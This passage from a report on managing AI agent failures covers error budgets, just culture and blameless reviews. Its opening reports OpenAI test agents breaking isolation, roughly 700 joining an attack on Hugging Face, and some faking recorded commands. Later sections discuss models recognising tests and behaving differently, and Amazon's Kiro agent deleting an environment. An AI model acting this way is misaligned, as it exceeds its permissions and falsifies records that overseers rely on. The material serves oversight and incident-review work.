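Part of the explanation is that OpenAI watched its tests less closely than other work. It used software to look for signs of trouble in models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

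People also missed a chance to stop the run. On 27 June, a month after another team had seen warning signs, a security tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to one of the tests, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but strange behaviour may well have looked normal in a test of hacking ability. If so, staff found this failure easy to dismiss because they expected failures in a test, which is also what makes test failures easy to report.

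An employer can guard against this by treating any breach of the isolation as a live failure. If the refund agent gives an invented customer too much money, the tester adds it to the list, but if the agent reaches a real payment system, the tester stops the run and calls somebody with authority. As part of its plan, OpenAI is defining similar rules for which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop or restart a run. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

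The choice of test tasks seems to have contributed as well. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI concluded that agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they went on. If a planted fault makes a task impossible, an agent that stops and flags the problem should therefore get full marks.

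OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another despite controls meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded commands. The fakes were small, but they are a good reason to store an agent's logs where it can't alter them.

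The investigation also gives a rare figure for staff time. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, mostly examining one week of activity, and had software to help them read more than a thousand transcripts. The six days don't include the time OpenAI staff spent collecting data and answering questions.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope. So the evidence about what OpenAI's staff did comes mainly from OpenAI. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) notes that the company's report also omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without that prompt, outsiders can't fully judge how far the agents departed from their instructions.

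A refund agent is very unlikely to do anything like this, because nobody has told it to break into software. But a failure in a test is harmless only while the test system stays isolated, and an employer with far simpler agents can still leave a live password in that system.

### Would the agent behave the same way outside the test?

A model may be able to tell that it is in a test and change its behaviour, which would make a clean result weak evidence that it behaves well in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, points out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences.

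There is good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 where guessing gives 0.5. An outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. However, earlier work described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) found that the best model was still worse than a simple human baseline at telling test transcripts from real ones.

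The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more mixed. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. According to its findings, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and effects on other evaluations were limited. Anthropic added that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same caution would operate in live use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

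The objection is sound, but the measured effects on behaviour are sometimes small. Much of this research also concerns harmful or deceptive conduct, whereas an agent that misreads a refund policy will probably misread it in a test too.

For most employers, ordinary differences between the test and the live system are likely to matter more than whether the agent recognises a test. Yue's agent failed in her real inbox without any need for such recognition. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, so the test had made the models look much worse than they would be in normal use. A tester should therefore use exactly the configuration that staff will use.

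A failure in a test proves that the agent can fail in that way. A clean result proves less, however many runs it took, because the agent may have recognised the test. Running the agent beside human staff helps because the messages are real, although its lack of access to payments might reveal that it is being tested. Employers could also borrow an idea from the UK AI Security Institute. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell tests from real use. A shop could do a crude version of the second check by asking its agent which cases look artificial, then fixing the details it names.

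### Live failures can stay hidden

A generous test environment could make staff less willing to report live failures. If employees are thanked for reporting test failures but blamed for live ones, they will learn to report only test failures. Anyone who reports a live failure may also be asked why nobody caught it in testing. Meanwhile, executives see a long list of test failures and conclude that staff are willing to report problems. This is a prediction based on the incentives, and how often it happens is unknown.

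One remedy is to treat a live failure as a gap in the tests. The test team tries to reproduce it and adds it to the set of cases that every later version of the agent has to pass. The clerk who reported it should hear when that happens.

Managers should also count test reports and live reports separately. If people filed ten reports a week about an agent in testing and file none after it starts handling a hundred times as many cases, it's more likely that they have stopped reporting than that the agent has become very reliable.

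Leaders can help by talking about failures that happened outside a test. McKinsey describes how Sam Yagan, a former head of the dating company Match, told his assembled staff that he thought he had overpaid for an acquisition by $50 million. After users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, emailed the team that built it because he didn't want them to regret taking the risk.

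A manager who approved wider permissions for an agent has a reason not to want bad news about it, because each live failure makes the approval look like a mistake. Staff should be able to report failures to someone else.

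## How can acceptable failure be defined in advance?

Acceptable failure is the kind and amount of failure that an organisation has said in advance it will tolerate and not punish. Without this definition, managers tend to decide how bad a failure was after they know its consequences, and staff have to guess how it will be judged before they report it. The definition has to cover how much an agent can get wrong before somebody restricts it. It also has to cover who is accountable for what the agent does, which many companies don't seem to have decided.

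### Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

For *The Adaptive Advantage* (2026), the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a consequential error. According to Entrepreneur, about a quarter chose the employee using the tool, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure. On these figures, two leaders picked at random would name the same party only about one time in five (3 × 0.25² + 0.1² ≈ 0.2). Leaders at the same company may agree more often, but an employee can't assume they will.

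Jeremy Korst of GBK Collective, a co-author, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders about this, they most often reply that they have never thought about it. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news article, reports his remark and more of the survey, which found that 48% of managers let AI do work but want a person to approve it first, 35% use AI for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act alone with monitoring or spot checks. So in most of these workplaces a person signs off the output and is easy to blame if the output is wrong.

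What a company calls its agents may also affect who feels responsible. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with managers in human resources and finance in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them, and the rest that they came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them. All managers in the same field got the same documents.

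Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. This group made up 23% of the 1,261 people in an initial survey. The table gives approximate results for that group.

| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
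|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of their flags that were correct. Asking for another review made money only for managers who had missed more than half of the errors, and lost money for those who had caught most of them. The human label did not lead to the same drop in accuracy, so delegation in general doesn't seem to be the problem.

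These results need caution because, if 23% of the analysed managers were in the affected group, each label had only about 60 of them. Companies that put agents on their charts also differ from other companies, though Wiles and colleagues found that neither industry, company size nor managers' own use of AI reproduced the pattern. Popular accounts tend to omit that the results apply only to the affected group. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers in general found 18% fewer errors, and Rogelberg's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also leaves out the restriction.

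Wiles advises giving every agent a human owner. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she says that the owner will be held responsible if the agent does something wrong. Several software executives recommend much the same in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*, which adds that the owner must have the authority to change or suspend the agent's work.

Naming an owner removes the confusion but could make reporting worse. If "held responsible" means punished, the owner has the most to lose from a report and is often the person best able to suppress it. It would be better to make the owner responsible for restricting the agent, finding out why it failed and getting it fixed. An owner who does this promptly has met that responsibility, however badly the agent behaved.

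### How Google budgets for failure

An error budget is a stated amount of failure that an organisation allows in a given period, with an agreed response if it is used up. Google's reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, popularised the idea. Betsy Beyer and colleagues describe it in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016).

At Google, developers want to release new features quickly, while reliability engineers want few changes, because changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages. To avoid arguing over each release, the two sides agree on an availability target below 100%, and the gap between the target and 100% is the budget. A service with a 99.9% target can be down for 0.1% of the time, which is 43.2 minutes in thirty days.

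Developers can keep releasing features while some of the budget remains. If a bad release takes the service down for 20 minutes, they have 23.2 minutes left and may decide to be more careful. Once they have used up the whole budget, they stop releasing. Google's example policy, published in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), exempts only the most urgent problems and security fixes from this freeze, which lasts until the service is back within its target. The policy also requires a review whenever a single incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget.

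When the error budget runs out, the team has to work on reliability instead of features, as everyone knew beforehand. Nobody loses pay or gets a reprimand for using up the budget.

Google also worries about services that fail too rarely. Its engineers found that other teams had come to rely on an internal system called Chubby as if it could never go down, so they deliberately switch it off for a while in any quarter when it has had no significant unplanned outage. People who are meant to check an agent could similarly come to rely on it too much if it hasn't failed for months, which is another reason to plant faults.

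Monitoring software can count minutes of downtime without anybody's help, but it may miss an agent's mistakes. A refund for the wrong amount, for example, may look normal in the log until a clerk or a customer notices it. An error budget for an agent therefore depends partly on people being willing to report the errors they find.

### A worked example: the refund agent

Suppose the online shop's refund agent has passed its staged trials and now takes 20,000 actions a month (all numbers here are invented). The shop sets a budget of 40 reversible errors a month, or 0.2% of actions. Money is hard to recover once paid, so the shop holds each refund for a day before paying it. An error counts as reversible if someone can cancel or correct it before any customer loses out, and a mistaken payment that gets past the hold counts as irreversible.

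| Failure | Monthly budget | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible error | 40 | At 30, the agent's owner looks for common causes and postpones any new permissions. At 40, the agent may only draft refunds, and a clerk approves each one. |
| Action outside the agent's permissions | None | The owner pauses the agent at the first case and investigates. |
| Irreversible act | None | As above. |
| Harm to a customer or other outsider | None | As above, and the shop puts the harm right. |

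A failure with no budget can still happen, but the shop acts on the first case instead of waiting for a set number. Staff who report one get the same protection as staff who report a misspelt name, as far as the law lets the shop promise it. The shop most needs to hear about these failures, so protecting only the reports of trivial ones would be perverse.

The limit of 40 is stricter than it looks, because an agent whose true error rate is exactly 0.2% will average 40 errors a month and reach the limit in about half of all months. If errors occur independently, an agent has to average about 30 a month, or 0.15%, to reach the limit in only one month out of twenty. Even that agent would set off the warning about half the time, so the response to a warning should be quick, such as an hour spent reading the month's errors.

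Counting the errors is harder than setting the limit. If clerks check a random sample of 1,000 actions and find two errors, that suggests 40 errors in the whole month, but with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 144. The shop would also need customers' complaints, automatic comparisons with the order records, and reports from staff. Many companies would have to start counting errors from scratch. Among leaders whose departments measure their returns on AI, only 37% track reductions in error rates, according to the Wharton findings in Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem*.

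The count also depends on what share of errors the shop finds. If it finds 60%, an agent that makes 40 errors will have only 24 on its record. If staff become more willing to report and the shop finds 90%, the same agent will have 36 and will set off the warning without having got worse. When the count rises, a manager should check the random sample before concluding that the agent has deteriorated.

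The limit also gives clerks a reason not to report errors as the count approaches it. When the count stands at 39, a clerk who reports one more error gives the whole team more refunds to approve by hand, which colleagues won't welcome. The shop can reduce this pressure by setting aside money for overtime and lowering the team's targets while the agent is restricted. If it does neither, it should expect some errors to go unreported and a suspicious number of months to end with a count of 38 or 39.

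### Judging the person separately

The budget covers what the shop will tolerate from the agent, but not how to treat the employee who was using it. Managers can easily confuse the two.

A clerk may follow every instruction and the agent may still send one customer's address to another. The shop can't tolerate that outcome, but the clerk did nothing wrong. Another clerk may turn off the one-day hold on payments to clear a backlog before the weekend, and all the refunds may happen to be correct. This uses none of the budget, yet the clerk took a risk they had no authority to take. A manager who judges people by results will punish the careful clerk and never hear about the other one. Braun (2026), in *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure*, describes this as hindsight bias. People who know what happened judge the decision by its outcome, and see warning signs that were not obvious at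 the time.

Amy Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong* (2023) offers a way to sort the failures themselves:

- A **basic failure** has a single cause in familiar territory. A clerk types a refund limit of £200 into the agent's instructions instead of £20.
- A **complex failure** has several causes, none of which would have been enough alone. The Meta incident of March 2026 looks like one of these.
- An **intelligent failure** is the unwanted result of a thoughtful attempt at something new. The people involved had a goal and a good reason to think the attempt might work, and they kept it as small as they could. An example would be trying the agent on 50 returns of a kind it had never handled, and finding that it misread a third of them.

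Edmondson wants organisations to welcome intelligent failures and prevent as many others as they can. The Carnegie Foundation's *Acceptable Failure*, written for people trying to improve schools, similarly accepts failure when the work matters, when people have managed the consequences, and when they learn from the result. It also advises starting small unless confidence in the idea is high, people are ready to carry it out, and the consequences of failing are acceptable. An employer can therefore check whether a trial would qualify before it starts, since its size and purpose are already known.

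A careless person and a careful one can both cause a basic failure, so none of this settles whether anyone deserves discipline. David Marx later taught a version of just culture that addresses this question by separating three kinds of conduct. Human error is an unintended slip or lapse, and the employer should console the person and fix whatever made the slip likely. At-risk behaviour is a risky habit that the person either doesn't recognise as dangerous or believes is justified. The employer should coach them and remove the reasons for the habit. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk without justification, and it can warrant punishment.

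Most of the difficult cases with agents will probably be risky habits. A clerk who has approved 200 of the agent's refunds and found nothing wrong will start to skim. Skimming is a bad way to check refunds, but nearly anybody would do it, and it may be the only way to meet a target of 100 approvals an hour. Braun argues that people's shortcuts often serve the organisation's goals more than their own. A clerk who has already seen the agent pay the wrong customers and still approves refunds unread is much closer to recklessness.

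James Reason's substitution test helps with the cases in between. He took it from Neil Johnston, who worked on human factors in aviation. The manager asks whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have done the same thing in the same circumstances, knowing only what the employee knew. If the answer is probably yes, blaming the employee makes little sense, and the next person in the job is likely to repeat the mistake.

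With agents, an employer can come fairly close to actually running this test. It could give five colleagues the same task without telling them what went wrong, and ask each to write instructions for the agent. Engineers would then run each set of instructions 20 times in the test environment, because equally poor wording might succeed once by luck. If three of the five sets produce the same failure, the original wording was ordinary. If none do, the evidence against the employee is weaker than it seems, because people who know they are in an exercise will be more careful than someone busy with other work.

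### The retailer that emailed 18,000 customers

Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, told Bloomberg about an employee at a large American retailer who used AI to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the instructions led the bot to send false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 people in under six hours, and the retailer then received thousands of service requests. Entrepreneur and Báo Hà Tĩnh both repeated the story, but neither named the retailer or gave its side. Teramind sells software that monitors employees, so it benefits from stories in which an employee's mistake goes unnoticed for hours.

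If the story is accurate, the bot misled customers in emails that can't be recalled. The refund shop's rules would allow no failures of this kind, and the owner would pause the bot at the first false message.

A monthly budget of 40 false messages would have been useless anyway, because the bot sent at least 50 a minute on average. Budgets work for errors that occur separately and slowly, but a faulty instruction can repeat one error thousands of times before anybody looks at a dashboard. The retailer needed an automatic cap that stopped the bot after, say, 100 messages until somebody had read a few of them.

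This was a complex failure, although Walter's account makes it sound like a basic one caused only by the mistake in the instructions. The mistake reached 18,000 people because the bot could also send email without approval, had no limit on how much it sent, and ran for hours without setting off an alarm. The employee may have controlled only one of the failure's causes. The failure was also too large to be an intelligent one. If the employee had tried the same faulty instruction on 20 customers, with somebody reading the replies, the retailer could have quickly apologised to all of them.

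How to judge the employee depends on facts that nobody has published. If they misworded the instruction, that was human error. If they skipped a test run because everybody in the department does, that was a risky shared habit. If they saw the false notices going out and left the bot running, that was reckless. The substitution test would probably clear them of blame for the wording, since plenty of people write a faulty instruction on the first attempt. It might not clear them of blame for letting the bot email every customer on its first day, if colleagues would have started with a few. If someone else gave the bot that much access, the test should be applied to that person for that decision.

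This judgement doesn't depend on how much harm the failure caused. An employee whose slip leads to 18 wrong emails deserves the same treatment as one whose identical slip leads to 18,000. Few managers would find that rule easy to follow after a week of angry customers, which is a good reason to write it down in advance.

### Do budgets make failure normal?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings after flights since 1981, although the design did not allow for any damage.

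The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that each time the damage appeared, engineers and managers analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a safe margin, and flew again, rather than simply breaking the rules or gambling with the crew's lives. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, and they came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

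An error budget could also make errors seem normal, with official approval. A shop that sets a budget of 40 errors a month has told its staff that 40 errors are normal. A clerk who notices the twelfth may not bother to report it, because the total is still well under the limit. If everybody has come to depend on the agent and it exceeds the limit three months in a row, somebody will suggest raising the budget to 60.

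Defenders of failure budgets can reply that a budget sets a numerical limit, while informal tolerance grows without anyone deciding that it should. When the count reaches the limit of 40, managers must either restrict the agent or openly change the rule. NASA, by contrast, compared each new kind of damage with damage it had already accepted, so its standard moved a little each time.

Requiring a stop when a failure passes a set limit is a good safeguard, but it can fail if managers can waive it. After a shuttle flight in April 1985, NASA engineers found that gas had burned through one of the main O-rings. NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was dealt with. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident counted six consecutive waivers of that constraint before the shuttle's last launch. Flights continued because a waiver was easier to get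 than a new joint design.

A budget will only force a stop if getting an exception is harder than stopping the agent. In the refund shop, the head of finance could decide on exceptions instead of customer service, which gains most from keeping the agent running. Each exception would need a written reason and an end date, which staff could read. The shop could raise the budget only between periods, and never because the agent keeps exceeding it.

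The shop also has to look at what the errors are. O-ring damage mattered because it showed that the joint didn't work as its designers thought, which a count of damaged seals would not have shown. Google's example policy partly addresses this by requiring a team to prioritise a fix when one type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget. The refund shop could apply the same threshold to its monthly count, so that eight errors with the same cause would start a review even if the agent had made no others. This only works if clerks also report errors that are within budget, and the shop should tell them to do so when it announces the number.

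The substitution test can show that one person shouldn't take the blame for a habit the whole team shares, but it can't show that the habit is safe. Most of the engineers who accepted the O-ring damage would probably have passed the test, because experienced colleagues looking at the same data reached the same conclusion.

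## What should leaders do in failure reviews?

A leader should attend the review, explain which of their own decisions contributed to the failure, pay for the repairs and tell staff afterwards what changed. Discipline belongs in a separate process. Attending without doing the rest can do harm. In a randomised study of American hospitals, senior managers visited wards to ask about safety problems, and nurses there came to think slightly worse of their hospital's progress than nurses elsewhere did.

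### A blameless review, step by step

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes how the company's engineers review outages. The 2018 workbook has its own version of the chapter, with examples of a good and a bad review.

Suppose that the online shop's refund agent pays 31 customers for a whole order when each had returned only one item. (The details are invented.) The shop's one-day hold on payments didn't help, because the agent approved these refunds on a Saturday and no clerk works at weekends. The money went out on Sunday, and a clerk noticed on Monday. Google's procedure would run like this:

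1. **Trigger.** Teams decide beforehand which events require a review, so that everyone knows when one is necessary. Google's common triggers include any loss of data, and any failure that a person had to find because the monitoring missed it. Anyone with a stake in an event can also ask for a review. The refunds qualify because the shop's budget allows no irreversible errors. For near misses, Google (2023) suggests asking whether the event would have met the criteria without luck.
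2. **Timeline.** Everybody involved helps to write down what happened and when. Google's good example came out less than a week after the incident ended. The bad one took four months, and the same failure happened again in the meantime.
3. **Contributing causes.** The reviewers assume that people meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, advise against ending the inquiry at a human error. They would ask whether a new recruit, or a sleepy engineer at 4 a.m., could have made the same mistake, and why the system let them.
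4. **Actions.** Each repair needs one owner, a priority, a date and a clear finishing point. "Improve refund checks" has no finishing point. "Stop the hold from expiring at weekends, and confirm that a test refund entered on Saturday is still there on Monday" does. Google's bad example proposes to make humans less error-prone. If another team has to do the work, it should agree to the task and the date before anyone publishes the review.
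5. **Circulation.** Senior engineers check the draft for gaps, and then it goes to everyone who could learn from it, without any information that identifies customers.

Lunney and colleagues, drawing on thousands of reviews at Google, say the most common failing is lack of follow-up. Engineers finished urgent repairs sooner on average than minor ones. But among the repairs still open, second-priority ones had waited almost as long as the lowest-priority ones, so marking a repair as important doesn't guarantee anyone will do it.

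Google is confident that its reviews have led to fewer outages, but it publishes no comparison that would prove this. In one case it describes, engineers retried a failed command to retire a single rack of servers. Within minutes the software had wiped every machine of that type worldwide, because it treated an empty list as meaning "no filter". The engineers spent several weeks adding checks to the automation, whereas a warning to be more careful would have left the fault in place. Three years later a similar incident did much less damage, which Google credits to those checks.

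### What an agent case needs

An ordinary review template will miss some of what matters about an agent. The shop should add four records:

| Record | At the shop | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| The full instruction, including standing ones | "Refund returned orders in full" | Nobody had told the agent how to treat part of an order |
| Permissions, and who approved them | £100 per order, raised from £20 by the operations director | Under the old limit, a clerk would have handled most of these refunds |
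| Model version | The supplier had switched to a new version on Thursday | The old version had read the instruction as the team meant it |
| Checks that people were expected to make | A clerk samples 50 refunds each weekday | Nobody looked at Saturday's refunds before the hold ended |

Someone who read only the agent's log would see the instruction but wouldn't know the office was empty. The last row needs particular care because the written procedure may describe a different check from the one people do. If clerks have been sampling ten refunds a day since the summer, reviewers need a clerk to tell them.

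The agent's owner should save the logs and note the model version on the first day, before the supplier deletes the logs or withdraws the model. If the model has been updated, engineers can then run the same instruction on the old and new versions to check whether the update mattered.

Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, describe a further difficulty, "trust ambiguity", in which people lose confidence in both the system's output and their own judgement after an AI error. Teams normally work out what went wrong by talking it through, but an AI system's lack of transparency makes this harder. An agent can be asked to explain its mistake, as a colleague can, but its explanation may be wrong, so the review should check it against the log.

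Stress and Resilience's *Why Psychological Safety Matters More In AI-Enabled Teams* lists steps that Edmondson and her colleagues recommend, starting with treating AI as a learning process and not just a way of getting work done. This is sensible but vague. At the shop, it could mean telling clerks, before the agent starts work, that nobody yet knows how it will handle unusual returns and that finding out is part of their job. A clerk who then reports a bad refund is doing what the manager asked. The manager would also have to give clerks time to look for problems, because expecting 100 approvals an hour amounts to telling them to put speed before learning.

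Agents may also fail too often for teams to fully review every failure. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, who reported an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the previous year, counting any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. About 17% of incidents, or roughly nine a year, took more than four hours to contain. A team can manage nine full reviews a year, and could look for repeated causes among the other incidents in a short monthly meeting. The true number of incidents is probably much higher, because executives don't hear about errors that staff quietly fix.

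### The leader's own decisions

A leader's decisions about deadlines, staffing and permissions belong in the timeline with everyone else's. The operations director raised the refund limit three weeks before the failure to clear a backlog before the Christmas sale. In the spring she had ended weekend shifts to save money. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but they contributed to the failure, and the clerks know about them. If she doesn't mention them, a clerk has to choose between raising them in front of her and leaving them out.

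She should therefore bring them up first. She could say that she raised the limit without asking what happens to held refunds at weekends. This is a little embarrassing for her, but it makes it easier for the clerk to admit that he has been checking ten refunds a day instead of 50.

When she asks about other people's decisions, she should try to find out why they made sense at the time. If she asks "What did your screen show, and what else were you dealing with?", she might learn that the sample arrives at 4 p.m., when the phones are busiest. The shop can fix that by sending the sample in the morning. "Why didn't you check the sample?" sounds like an accusation and would probably get an apology instead.

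Leaders should keep failure reviews separate from discipline. The people running the review shouldn't decide on punishment, and the tests of culpability described earlier belong in a different meeting with different people. Occasionally somebody will say something that suggests real recklessness. The facilitator should then stop that line of questioning and refer the matter to that other meeting, and everyone should know before they speak that this can happen. The separation is never perfect, since a line manager who hears an admission can't forget it when writing an appraisal.

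Before the meeting ends, the director should also find the money and staff time for each repair. If changing the hold takes an engineer four days, somebody has to say which other job will wait. A month later, she should tell the whole team which repairs are finished, which she has dropped, and why. Staff can accept that a repair was too expensive, but if they hear nothing, they have reason to think nobody read the review. Lunney and colleagues recommend closing any action the team will never have time for, because it distracts from the others.

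### Amazon's outages

Amazon's public explanation of a December 2025 outage shows how a leader's decision about permissions can look like an employee's mistake. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage interrupted a service at Amazon's cloud business for 13 hours. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Employees also described a second outage involving an AI tool.

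Amazon blamed user error in both cases. It called AI's involvement a coincidence and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also said the December outage affected a single service in part of mainland China. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because in both an engineer was using Kiro with enough access to do the damage. If the engineer's permissions were too broad, somebody had granted them or failed to check them, so "user error" describes at most one of the causes. Amazon seems to have understood this, because after the incident it began to require peer review for access to live systems. A review should also have considered a target, reported by the Financial Times, for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week, though it is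 unknown whether that target influenced the engineer.

In March 2026 the newspaper reported that Amazon's retail business had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, and that a briefing note had listed AI-assisted changes as one factor. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. Outsiders can't settle this without the internal reviews. But the phrase "user error", like Meta's statement about its own incident that month, could discourage staff from reporting the next failure.

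### Will junior staff speak in front of a senior manager?

Low-status staff may well not speak up in a failure review. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) reviews earlier research which found that people with low status speak less in groups and withhold information. The paper also reports a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 newborn intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer about speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists.

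Nembhard and Edmondson asked nurses and therapists how much the doctors in charge invited and valued other people's contributions, which they call leader inclusiveness. Units that scored one point higher for inclusiveness, on a seven-point scale, scored about half a point higher for psychological safety (*B* = 0.53). Differences in inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in psychological safety between units. The gap in psychological safety between doctors and other staff was also smaller where doctors were more inclusive.

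This is a strong association, but it comes from a single survey, which only 46% of the staff who received it answered. Staff who already feel safe may rate their doctors more highly, and a generally happy unit would score well on both scales. The survey also didn't count error reports, so it can't show that inclusive doctors hear about more errors. The definition is still useful because it separates inviting input from appreciating it. A director who asks for bad news and then argues with it has only done the inviting, which Nembhard and Edmondson expect to achieve little without appreciation.

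Setting a speaking order might help. Each person could write a short account before the meeting, so that nobody adjusts their story to fit the director's account. The director would speak first about her own decisions, but give no opinion on the causes until everyone else has spoken. If she said early on that the model update was probably to blame, a clerk who suspects the weekend rota would have to contradict her.

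A separate facilitator could help too. Google gives an example of a vice-president who tells a review meeting that someone must have known the plan was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. An engineer redirects the discussion by asking whether there were warning signs, and why people might have dismissed them. It's a good reply, but correcting a vice-president takes courage. It takes less for a facilitator from another department whose job includes interrupting senior people. The facilitator shouldn't report to the director.

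These suggestions are inferred from what Nembhard and Edmondson found about status. Their study did not test speaking order or facilitators. In a small company where the director is everybody's boss, two meetings may work better. Staff would first establish the timeline without her, using a written account of her decisions. She would then join them for the second meeting to agree on the repairs.

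Senior people can also make a review less frightening. At a Google staff meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The audience of thousands, including the company's founders, applauded him. His failure was easy to applaud because he had tested the release thoroughly and reversed it at once. Staff would learn more from how the founders treated someone whose mistake had lasted all day.

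### When managers ask and nothing happens

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested what happens when senior managers go looking for problems. They recruited 92 randomly chosen American hospitals and picked 24 of them at random for an 18-month programme. Chief executives and other senior managers watched staff at work, held safety meetings and helped choose which problems to solve. Before and after the programme, nurses rated from one to five whether quality and safety were improving.

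The study compared 56 participating work areas with 138 similar areas in other hospitals. Average ratings fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the participating areas and stayed at about 3.8 elsewhere. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, the study estimated that the programme lowered ratings by 0.17 points relative to the other areas, with a margin of error from almost zero to about a third of a point. The harm was small, but a programme that took up so much of senior managers' time should have had some benefit.

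Tucker and Singer suspect that managers raised expectations and then disappointed them. On average, staff in each area identified 19 problems, and the hospital acted on 11. In one emergency department, a manager spent an entire safety meeting getting staff to rank their problems, and the department solved none of them. At another hospital, nurses pointed out that the room where they prepared medicines was too cramped for two people to work at once, and managers moved the work to a larger room. Ratings there rose from 3.6 to 4.7. Singer later warned in Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that asking about problems and then doing nothing creates "a negative spiral around safety culture".

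Ratings improved more where senior managers took responsibility for getting problems solved. Assigning them all of the problems rather than none was associated with a gain of 0.79 points. On that basis, a rise of 23 percentage points in the share assigned to them would correspond to a gain of about 0.18, roughly enough to cancel the programme's average harm. The paper's text gives the full 0.79 for that rise, which doesn't fit its own figures. Areas also did better when easy problems made up more of the problems they solved, although this finding comes from just 24 areas in eight hospitals. Solving more of the highest-priority problems made no clear difference.

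The explanation is plausible, but the study supports it less firmly than it supports the average result. Tucker and Singer did not randomise which problems managers took on, and well-run hospitals may do more of everything right. The share of problems that an area addressed also didn't predict its ratings, as it should have if action were all that mattered. Perhaps nurses cared more about who took responsibility, or about a few visible repairs. The ratings are also opinions, and a visit that makes nurses notice more hazards could lower their ratings while the ward becomes safer. Hospitals wouldn't share their incident records, so nobody could check whether this happened.

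These were visits to hospital wards, not reviews of agent failures. The sensible lesson for a leader in a failure review is to take charge of some repairs personally and finish an easy one quickly. The operations director, for example, could get the hold changed within the week. Serious causes still need attention even if they take months to fix, and Tucker and Singer also think organisations should work on both kinds of problem.

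### Incidents that reach the board

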